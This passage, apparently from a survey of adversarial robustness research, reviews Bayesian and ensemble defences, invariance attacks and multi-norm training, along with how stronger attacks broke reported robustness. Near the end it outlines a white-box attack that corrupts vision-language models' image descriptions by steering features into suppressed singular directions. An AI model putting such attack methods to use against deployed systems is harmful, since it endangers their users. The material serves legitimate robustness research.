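Real images don't lie exactly in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance, and the rest is spread over the other directions. Training acts on the weights in those directions too, and may increase them if the small variations there help to predict the label, as non-robust features do. Image classifiers also remain fragile even though weight decay, which has much the same effect as l2 regularisation, is already a standard part of their training. Leftover weights are therefore probably only a small part of the problem on photographs.

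### Averaging over many networks that fit the data

A Bayesian neural network uses a distribution over weights instead of one setting. The distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to weights that fit the data well and that seemed plausible beforehand. To classify an image, the system draws many networks from the posterior and averages their predictions.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this averaging cancels off-data sensitivity, just as averaging c = 3 and c = −3 does. Their argument has three steps:

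1. With unlimited data and an extremely wide network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the data manifold, the surface on which the data lie. The loss is constant along the surface, so its gradient can only point away from it.
2. For almost every point on the surface, and every network with a non-zero gradient there, another setting of the weights gives the same outputs on the data and exactly the opposite gradient at that point.
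3. If no weights seemed more plausible than others beforehand, both networks fit the data equally well and receive the same posterior probability, so their gradients cancel in the average.

The average gradient on the data is then zero, so it gives no direction for an attack to follow. The cancellation also requires the two kinds of network to fill equal volumes of weight space. In the example with c, a prior symmetric about zero guarantees equal volumes, but they are harder to establish for a large network.

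Carbone and colleagues point out that only some kinds of variation between networks help. They expect bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different random sample of the data, to give little protection. It makes networks differ mainly along the data surface, while the fragile directions lead away from that surface.

A zero gradient on the data also says little about points further away. Take two classifiers with the scores

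x₁ + 3x₂ − 10x₂²  and  x₁ − 3x₂ − 10x₂²

The two functions agree on the data and have opposite slopes in x₂ there. Their average, x₁ − 10x₂², is flat in x₂ at (1, 0), but moving x₂ by 0.32 in either direction brings the score to zero. An attack can use the slope in x₂ if it starts from a random point nearby, but not if it starts exactly at the data point.

Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate method available, or approximated it with variational inference, which needs less computation. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the HMC network for MNIST kept 97.0% accuracy under PGD and 96.0% under FGSM. Random changes of the same size reduced accuracy to 85.0%, and they also did more damage than PGD in two of the other three comparisons. The team took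 this as evidence that the gradients had vanished as predicted, but it is also one of the five warning signs of gradient masking.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a later study that Carbone co-wrote, reports that Bayesian networks were also substantially more robust than ordinary ones under attacks that use no gradients.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the code behind these results and found three problems. The code applied softmax twice. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which made the gradient zero for many images. The attack also averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. That gradient gives more weight to the networks that still answer correctly.

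After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, 40-step PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 2.2%, and that of the network trained by variational inference to 0.1%. They then trained their own networks and found no meaningful advantage over ordinary ones. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where HMC would have taken too much computation:

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
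|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference over weights | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference over functions | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

The last three are Bayesian methods. Two of them look much more robust than the ordinary network under the single-step attack, but the difference disappears under PGD. There was no significant advantage at smaller attack budgets either, so the result isn't just due to an attack strong enough to defeat every method.

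Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem for infinitely wide networks with unlimited data. The likely reason it doesn't carry over to real networks is that they share much of their weakness, and averaging cancels only the part that differs between them. Suppose each network's c is 3 or −3 at random. The average over ten networks then has a typical size of 0.95, and the distance to the boundary grows from 0.316 to about 0.73. If each c is instead 1 or 3 at random, the average settles near 2 and the distance near 0.45, however many networks the defender adds.

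Attacks often transfer between separately trained image classifiers, which is evidence that a large part of their weakness is shared. If non-robust features cause this shared weakness, averaging over free directions can't cancel it, because these features vary within the data and the weights that respond to them aren't free.

### Ensembles trained to disagree

If networks are too alike, a defender can train them to differ. ADP, one of the Caltech team's baseline ensembles, trains its networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, and also rewards the ensemble for being less certain. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), which introduced ADP, reports that it raised a five-network ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.4% to 44.2% under PGD at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

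ADP measures diversity by the outputs on training images. In the example with c, the classifiers with c = 3 and c = −3 have identical outputs on the data, so this measure would find no diversity between them, even though averaging them gives the largest gain. Networks can also disagree about which wrong class is second most likely and still be vulnerable to the same perturbation.

Tramèr and colleagues found several oddities in the original evaluation. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network. PGD was also less effective than a version of the same attack that started at the clean image. Both attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. That is just enough to reach the edge of the budget from the clean image, but not from a start near the opposite edge, which may explain why PGD did worse.

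They attacked the strongest published ADP ensemble at a budget of 0.01, improving the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As originally reported | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original. The perturbation limit was less than a third of the usual 8/255, so ADP did little or nothing to increase the perturbation an attacker needs.

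Two other ensembles failed in the same study. One gave each network a different two-class task and combined the answers through an error-correcting code. Its accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 5%. The other, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the average. This attack ignored the voting rule but still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

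ADP was designed to stop attacks from transferring between networks, but in tests by Mahmood and colleagues it didn't help even against attackers who couldn't see the weights. These attackers trained a substitute network on the ADP ensemble's outputs. Against them, ADP did slightly worse than an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, training the substitute on the ensemble's outputs instead of the original labels raised the attack's success rate by at least 20 percentage points. The substitute is trained to match the ensemble's combined output, so the attacker doesn't need to know how its members differ.

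Disagreement between classifiers could also help detect attacks. At the point (0.89, −0.33), the classifiers with c = 3 and c = −3 give different labels, so a system could refuse to answer there. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* proposes using the diversity of an ADP ensemble in this way and reports good detection of standard attacks.

An attacker who knows that a network rejects uncertain inputs can try to make it more certain. Feng and colleagues attacked Bayesian networks this way in two stages. The first 40 steps of PGD changed the predicted label, and another 40 made the network more certain while keeping the image within the perturbation budget. They scored detection on a scale where random rejection gets 50 and the worst possible detector gets 12.5. All three Bayesian methods scored about 20 on CIFAR-10, so they mostly rejected clean images and accepted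 attacked ones. HMC on MNIST scored 60, only slightly above chance.

### Robust loss along a connecting path

A path of low clean loss between two accurate networks doesn't guarantee anything about the robustness of the networks along it. In the example, two paths from c = 1 to c = −1 have the same clean loss, but one could pass through c = 0 and become more robust in the middle, while the other could detour through c = 10, where the boundary is only 0.1 away.

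*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measured the loss on attacked images, or robust loss, along paths between ordinarily trained networks. Loss on clean images stayed low along these paths, but robust loss rose to a barrier between the ends. Robust accuracy may not have fallen by as much, since robust loss also depends on confidence. Still, the barrier shows that behaviour under attack can change along a path that preserves ordinary behaviour.

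The study also found paths without the barrier by putting attacks into the search. An ordinary search chooses the bends θ of a path w(t; θ) to minimise the average clean loss along it. The robust version uses the robust loss ρ instead:

minimise over θ: the average of ρ(w(t; θ)) over t between 0 and 1

This worked both between adversarially trained networks and between ordinary ones. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) uses a similar search to connect two adversarially trained networks, and describes the training as closely resembling adversarial training. Any protection gained this way comes from the attacked images in the objective, and the path only limits the region searched.

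*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* reports that combining networks from a path into an ensemble helped very little against attacks, whether the path was ordinary or robust. It attributes this to similarity between the networks, which lets adversarial examples transfer among them. This is the closest published evidence on how the Caltech ensemble might perform under stronger attacks, although the Caltech team built its paths differently.

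### Switching models after an attack

A defender who can't find a more robust model might keep several accurate ones and switch to another after an attack. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness and argue that it saves retraining, because developers often already have many nearly equivalent models from trying different settings.

To explain when switching helps, they start from an inequality. If f₁ is the attacked model and f₂ its replacement, then on the attacked inputs

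error of f₂ ≤ error of f₁ + share of inputs on which f₁ and f₂ disagree

The same reasoning gives a lower limit, with a minus sign in place of the plus. If the attack fools f₁ on 80% of the inputs and the two models disagree on 10% of them, f₂ must be wrong on at least 70%. A useful replacement must therefore often disagree with the attacked model.

This holds only if disagreement is defined on the attacked inputs. Hsu and colleagues define it on the clean inputs, which was still a useful guide for their decision trees. But the classifiers with c = 3 and c = −3 never disagree on clean inputs, and the old attack fails completely against the c = −3 classifier. A defender who relied on disagreement on clean inputs would overlook that classifier as a replacement.

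Choosing a replacement by its performance on recorded attacks can select a more fragile model. All values of c have the same loss on clean data, but on the recorded attack point (0.89, −0.33) the score is 0.89 for c = 0, 1.89 for c = −3 and 4.2 for c = −10. The model with c = −10 therefore has the lowest loss on that point, although its boundary is only 0.1 from the data. A defender who chose it would replace a fragile model with one about three times as fragile. Computing a new attack on each candidate before choosing would instead select c = 0.

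Keeping more models also reduces privacy. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of decision trees on 100 data points and gave up to 200 trees to an algorithm that tries to reconstruct the training data. The algorithm made fewer errors when it had more trees, and fewer still when the trees were very different. Releasing more trees also raised the best accuracy that any of them achieved under the attack on the original tree. Part of that rise is expected, since the best of many trees will usually beat the best of a few. A defender also has to identify the right tree to benefit. On some datasets, a moderate number of trees gave much of the gain in accuracy before reconstruction improved sharply.

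Other defenders switch networks before every answer. In *Adversarial robustness in deep neural networks based on variable attributes*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a collection of CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures and trained most of them on noisy images. For each query, their system picks one to four networks at random and adds up their outputs. They keep the number small because an attack on a large group would transfer better to the next random choice. In their tests, even the most knowledgeable attacker struggled to beat the defence, especially when any wrong label counted as success.

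In the example, choosing between c = 3 and c = −3 at random gives partial protection. A perturbation of length 0.35 can fool one classifier but not both, so it succeeds half the time. An attacker who can try five times, with the classifier chosen at random each time, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A single perturbation needs a length of 1 to fool both classifiers. If the defender averages their scores instead, no perturbation shorter than 1 works, however often the attacker tries. Random switching is worse than averaging for this pair, although it can make the gradients of a large system harder to estimate.

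### When reduced transfer still helps

A defence can increase the size of the smallest successful perturbation without reducing the rate at which attacks transfer, or the reverse. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate as the share of examples fooling the surrogate model that also fool the target. A change of weights has only moved the weakness if this rate falls but new attacks need perturbations of the same size as before. It has removed some of the weakness if new attacks need larger perturbations.

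They also describe a measure that compares the two directly by dividing the change in the target's output under a transferred perturbation by the change under a perturbation computed on the target itself. For linear scores and l2 attacks, this ratio is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The sign of the cosine shows whether the transferred attack still pushes the score in the intended direction. The cosine is 0.99 from c = 3 to c = 2, and −0.8 from c = 3 to c = −3. It measures how well the transferred attack matches the target, but not how far away the boundary is.

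Lower transfer is useful when an attacker can't easily compute a new attack. That could be true if the weights are secret and the system limits queries, or if each failed attempt exposes the attacker. Lower transfer could also help a company that runs many copies of a classifier. If every copy has the same weights, one adversarial image works against all of them. Giving the copies different off-data weights might force an attacker to compute a new attack for each one, although every copy would be as fragile as before.

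The benefit lasts only while the attacker knows little about the model. Publishing the weights ends it, and an attacker with enough queries can train a substitute model. Attackers can also make their examples transfer better without learning anything about the target. Gu and colleagues describe methods that randomly resize and pad the image at each step of the attack, require the perturbation to work at several brightness scales, or attack several surrogates at once. A low fooling rate under plain PGD from a single surrogate may therefore overstate even this limited protection.

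## Does resistance to one kind of change create weakness to another?

Moving a network's weights can make old adversarial examples fail while leaving the network just as fragile to new ones. Training a network to resist small input changes may teach it to ignore changes that matter, or may protect it against perturbations that are small in one norm but not against those that are small in another.

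### When the class changes but the answer doesn't

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer without changing the image's true class. An invariance-based adversarial example changes the image until a person would label it differently, but the network still gives its original answer.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards. Its final state consists of the class scores and a remainder that the classifier doesn't use. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had the same 1,000 ImageNet scores as the first. They partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but doesn't train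 it to use the rest.

Those changes had no size limit, which can make the task trivial. An attacker who wants to turn an 8 into another digit that the network still calls an 8 could pick a digit that the network already misreads as an 8. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires the change to stay within a budget ε, as in an ordinary attack.

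### Sensitivity and blindness in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with scores Ax, the largest singular value of the matrix A is the most that A can stretch an input change, so it measures the classifier's worst-case sensitivity. The null space of A contains the input changes that don't affect the scores. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that the largest singular value and the null space can vary independently. If the rows of A are (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0), the classifier multiplies changes to the first input by 5 and changes to the second by only 0.01, while changes to the third have no effect. Lowering the 5 to 1 makes the classifier less sensitive but doesn't alter the null space.

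A linear classifier that computes ten scores from 3,072 inputs has a null space of at least 3,062 dimensions, and changes to the input within that space don't affect the scores. This is harmless only if those changes never affect the true class.

The input null space is different from an invariant direction in weight space. Take the score x₁ + c · x₂ again, with data points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Changing c changes the weights but not the scores of those two points. For a fixed c, moving any input along the direction (c, −1) leaves its score unchanged.

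Suppose a person labels each point by the sign of x₁. With c = 3, moving (1, 0) to (−1, 0.67) changes the true class but leaves the score at 1. With c = 0, the classifier ignores only x₂, which doesn't affect the true class, so it has no invariance-based adversarial examples. Changing c from 3 to 0 removes both kinds of weakness, so a classifier can become less sensitive to irrelevant changes without becoming less sensitive to relevant ones.

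A classifier can also have both weaknesses in different places. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, the two classes are spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and the classifier computes each point's length from all but ten coordinates. It classifies random test points almost perfectly. An attacker can make it mistake an outer point for an inner one by moving the point about 0.47 along the outer sphere, which puts more of its length into the ignored coordinates. Moving an inner point about 0.70 along the ignored coordinates takes it to the outer sphere, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Testing with only ordinary attacks would reveal no errors on the inner sphere.

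### The argument for a trade-off

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different true class. If a network gives the same answer for all changes to x of size up to some ε > ε*(x), it must be wrong on the nearest image of the other class.

A smaller budget avoids that error, but the network may still fail on larger changes that preserve the true class. A single radius can separate changes that preserve the class from changes that alter it only if every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of another class. Pixel distances don't have this property. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of l2 length 19, while random noise of the same length left the bird easy to recognise. They also proved that constructing a distance with this property is as hard as classifying perfectly.

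The argument proves a conflict only when the budget exceeds ε*(x) for some images. It doesn't prove that robustness within a safe budget causes errors elsewhere. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of error.

A network trained with too large a budget can still score very well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for a small model in which the true class is the sign of one input, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second input, always 1 or −1, matches the class about 99% of the time in the collected data, but little more often than chance elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second input has about 99% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.99. But an attacker can reverse the true class by changing the first input by slightly more than 0.5, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is zero when measured against the true class.

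### What people saw

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, where networks can withstand unusually large perturbations. For each of 100 digits, their program searched for a similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the original to look more like that digit, staying within the perturbation limit. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unmodified.

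| Change | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| A few pixels, about 26 on average | 55% |
| l-infinity, 0.3, by program | 21% |
| l-infinity, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4, by program | 37% |
| l-infinity, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 2019 version of the study reports only 48 and 14 images for the first two rows, counting images where at least 70% of people agreed on the new label. The higher figures are probably based on the most common answer.

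Robust networks often kept an image's original label when people gave it a new one. People relabelled only 21 images at a budget of 0.3. An undefended network agreed with the new label on seven of them (33%), and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. On the images with a few changed pixels, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time in the 2020 study but only 54% in the 2019 version, although the five defended networks scored the same in both.

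A more controlled comparison used networks with the same architecture, trained with different l-infinity budgets. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less with people, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. The result for these low-budget networks is a measured side effect that the argument about ε*(x) doesn't predict, because the test images had larger changes than the networks had trained on. Adding rotated and shifted digits to training increased agreement, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

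The clearest failure involved a certified classifier with a proven accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 images that a program altered at that budget, the classifier's labels matched the original labels for 96% but matched people's labels for only 63%. On the images altered by hand, they matched people's labels for 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people no longer see that digit. This failure depends on the budget. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

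### Too large a budget on photographs

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe a similar limit for CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They consider l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 imperceptible, while 16/255 can partly change what an image shows and 32/255 often changes the class. However, Bartoldson and colleagues judged some attacked images invalid even at 8/255, so the safe limit is somewhat unclear.

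Training with the larger budget lowered clean accuracy for all the methods they tried, and sometimes robustness too:

| Method | Training budget | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 8/255 | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 16/255 | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 49.9% | 19.7% |
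| AWP | 16/255 | 40.6% | 15.9% |

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting labels. An image of a frog attacked at 16/255 may look partly like a deer, but it is still labeled "frog" in training. Larger perturbations also make training harder in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of conflicting labels. Their own method lets the network's prediction shift partly toward another class when a large perturbation makes the image resemble that class.

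### From one norm to another

Linear classifiers show why robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. An l-infinity attack of size ε can lower a score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An l1 attack, which limits the total size of the changes, can lower it by ε times the largest absolute weight. Suppose one classifier has a single weight of 1 and another has 400 weights of 1/400. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 can lower either score by 0.031, but an l1 budget of 1 can lower the first by 1 and the second by only 0.0025.

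Across ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* found that robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than under l-infinity attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. Models trained against l-infinity attacks were consistently weakest against l1 attacks. Scionis and colleagues point out that available benchmarks don't cover sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels.

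Ordinary networks have almost no robustness, so most of the gap between norms comes from missing protection rather than new damage. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) also tested CIFAR-10 networks against six attacks that none of the networks had trained on. The table shows four of these attacks, and the last column counts the images that were still classified correctly under all six.

| Training | Few pixels | Fog | Gabor noise | JPEG | All six |
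|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 attacks | 79.0% | 41.4% | 40.5% | 48.4% | 12.8% |
| l2 attacks | 67.5% | 48.7% | 44.1% | 45.4% | 16.2% |
| l-infinity attacks | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.8% | 33.4% | 19.1% |
| Several norms (RAMP) | 55.5% | 40.5% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 26.1% |
| Method for natural image damage | 74.1% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last network resisted fog and Gabor noise far better than any adversarially trained one, but it had no robustness to the JPEG attack. Adversarial training may have made the other networks worse at handling fog, but we can't tell from this comparison because the last network's method was designed for that kind of damage.

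### Training against several norms

Defenders can train against several norms at once by picking an attack at random, averaging the losses, or using the worst attack on each image. The usual score is union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm, so it can't exceed the accuracy in the norm where the model is least accurate.

RAMP attacks each image in two norms and trains on the more damaging version. If the network still classifies the image correctly under the first attack, RAMP also trains the network to bring its output under the second attack closer to its output under the first. It then mixes in useful parts of the weight updates from ordinary training. With budgets of 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under all three attacks (union accuracy).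 Training on the average of the losses gave 40.1%, and training on the worst attack gave 44.0%, which is within run-to-run variation of RAMP's result. RAMP's l-infinity accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 47.4% for a similar network trained only against l-infinity attacks.

The drop was greater for a large network that had already been trained against l-infinity attacks. After fine-tuning with RAMP, its l-infinity accuracy was 54.7%, down from 65.87% on the leaderboard, and its union accuracy was 53.3%. The best union accuracy Jiang and Singh obtained on ImageNet was 29.1%.

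Fine-tuning can quickly add robustness in a norm where a network lacks it. Croce and Hein reported in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) that three passes through CIFAR-10, or one through ImageNet, made a network robust in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, even if it had started with no robustness in one of them. Their method trains only on l1 and l-infinity attacks.

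Those two norms can protect against l2 attacks as well. For any linear classifier, the squared l2 length of the weights is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest one. Robustness at l1 budget ε₁ and l-infinity budget ε∞ therefore guarantees robustness to l2 changes shorter than

√(ε₁ · ε∞)

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that earlier work derived certificates for every lp norm from certified l1 and l-infinity robustness. For an l1 budget of 12 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the corresponding l2 radius is 0.61, which covers the usual l2 budget of 0.5. When Jiang and Singh raised the l2 budget to 1.5, well above that radius, a ResNet-18 trained on only l1 and l-infinity attacks fell to 25.5% union accuracy, while RAMP reached 37.1%.

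In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) connected an l1-robust network to an l-infinity-robust one by a curve in weight space and trained the curve against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Networks near each end were most robust to attacks in that end's norm, and l2 robustness peaked at two points in between.

To use these differences, they built a system that sends each image through parts taken from different networks on the curve. An attacker can try to steer an image towards a part that is weak in the chosen norm, so they excluded networks with poor robustness in any norm. The system's union accuracy was higher than that of the strongest method they compared it with, by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet. *S2O* (2026) instead adds to RAMP a penalty based on the statistics of the weights, and reports the best union accuracy at two sets of budgets.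 Both methods still rely on attacked images during training.

### Extra pixels

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels. In their main experiment, the added pixels made up 96% of each image. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.00%.

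After the attack, Bai and colleagues reset the added pixels to their original value, and accuracy returned to 86.25%. Most of the damage must therefore have come through those pixels. Training had kept them constant, so it never penalised the network for reacting strongly when they changed. The researchers conclude that the network gained accuracy by building steep boundaries along the added dimensions.

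The experiment shows the sensitivity, but it does not show that the sensitivity caused the accuracy gain or made the network less robust overall. The original network had only 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it had almost no robustness to lose. The attacker also had 25 times as many values to change in the enlarged images. The network shrinks its input in the first layer, so larger images may have improved accuracy by preserving more detail. The ordinary network of similar design trained by Wei and colleagues reached 94.6% without added pixels.

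Resetting the pixels isn't a defence either. The attacker in the experiment didn't account for the reset, and one who knew about it would change only the original pixels. In some versions of the experiment, accuracy stayed near zero even after the reset, for instance when the enlargement factor and the step between the first layer's filter positions were both 2. The original pixels were clearly still vulnerable in those versions.

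### Directions that a layer suppresses

An attacker can also exploit a small singular value inside a network. If the attack moves the features entering a layer into directions that the layer almost erases, later layers receive little information about the image. These directions are in the layer's input space, so they are neither the null space of the whole network nor invariant directions in weight space.

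*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack based on this idea. The attack changes the image to push the features in selected layers towards the directions with the smallest singular values. For two of the three models tested, it also makes the features differ as much as possible from those of the clean image. The l-infinity limit on the change to the image ranged from 0.002 to 0.005 (about 1.3/255). The models' task was to describe 100 ImageNet pictures.

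The attack changed the descriptions more than six other attacks did, but the margin varied widely between models. Measured by how much wording the descriptions shared with the original ones, it did 30% to 98% more damage than the strongest of the others on Qwen2.5-VL, at most 19% more on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 3% more on Gemma 3. Targeting the directions with the largest singular values worked much less well on Qwen2.5-VL. An earlier attack that didn't target the directions with small singular values also moved features towards them in some layers, but not in the attention layers.

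Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that models with more of these suppressed directions are more vulnerable, but their counts only partly support this. The smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 24.9% of the layers they examined in Qwen2.5-VL, 27.7% in LLaVA-1.5 and 12.2% in Gemma 3. Gemma 3 fits the explanation, but LLaVA-1.5 has a larger share of such layers than Qwen2.5-VL and lost much less under attack. The link is a correlation across three models, and the team tested only white-box attacks.

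Limiting only the largest singular values would not stop a layer from suppressing some directions. But a layer can erase what the features represent only after they have moved a long way, so earlier layers must first amplify the tiny change to the image. A valid Lipschitz bound on the whole network therefore still limits the damage. Square orthogonal layers, which some certified networks use, avoid the problem because all their singular values are 1.
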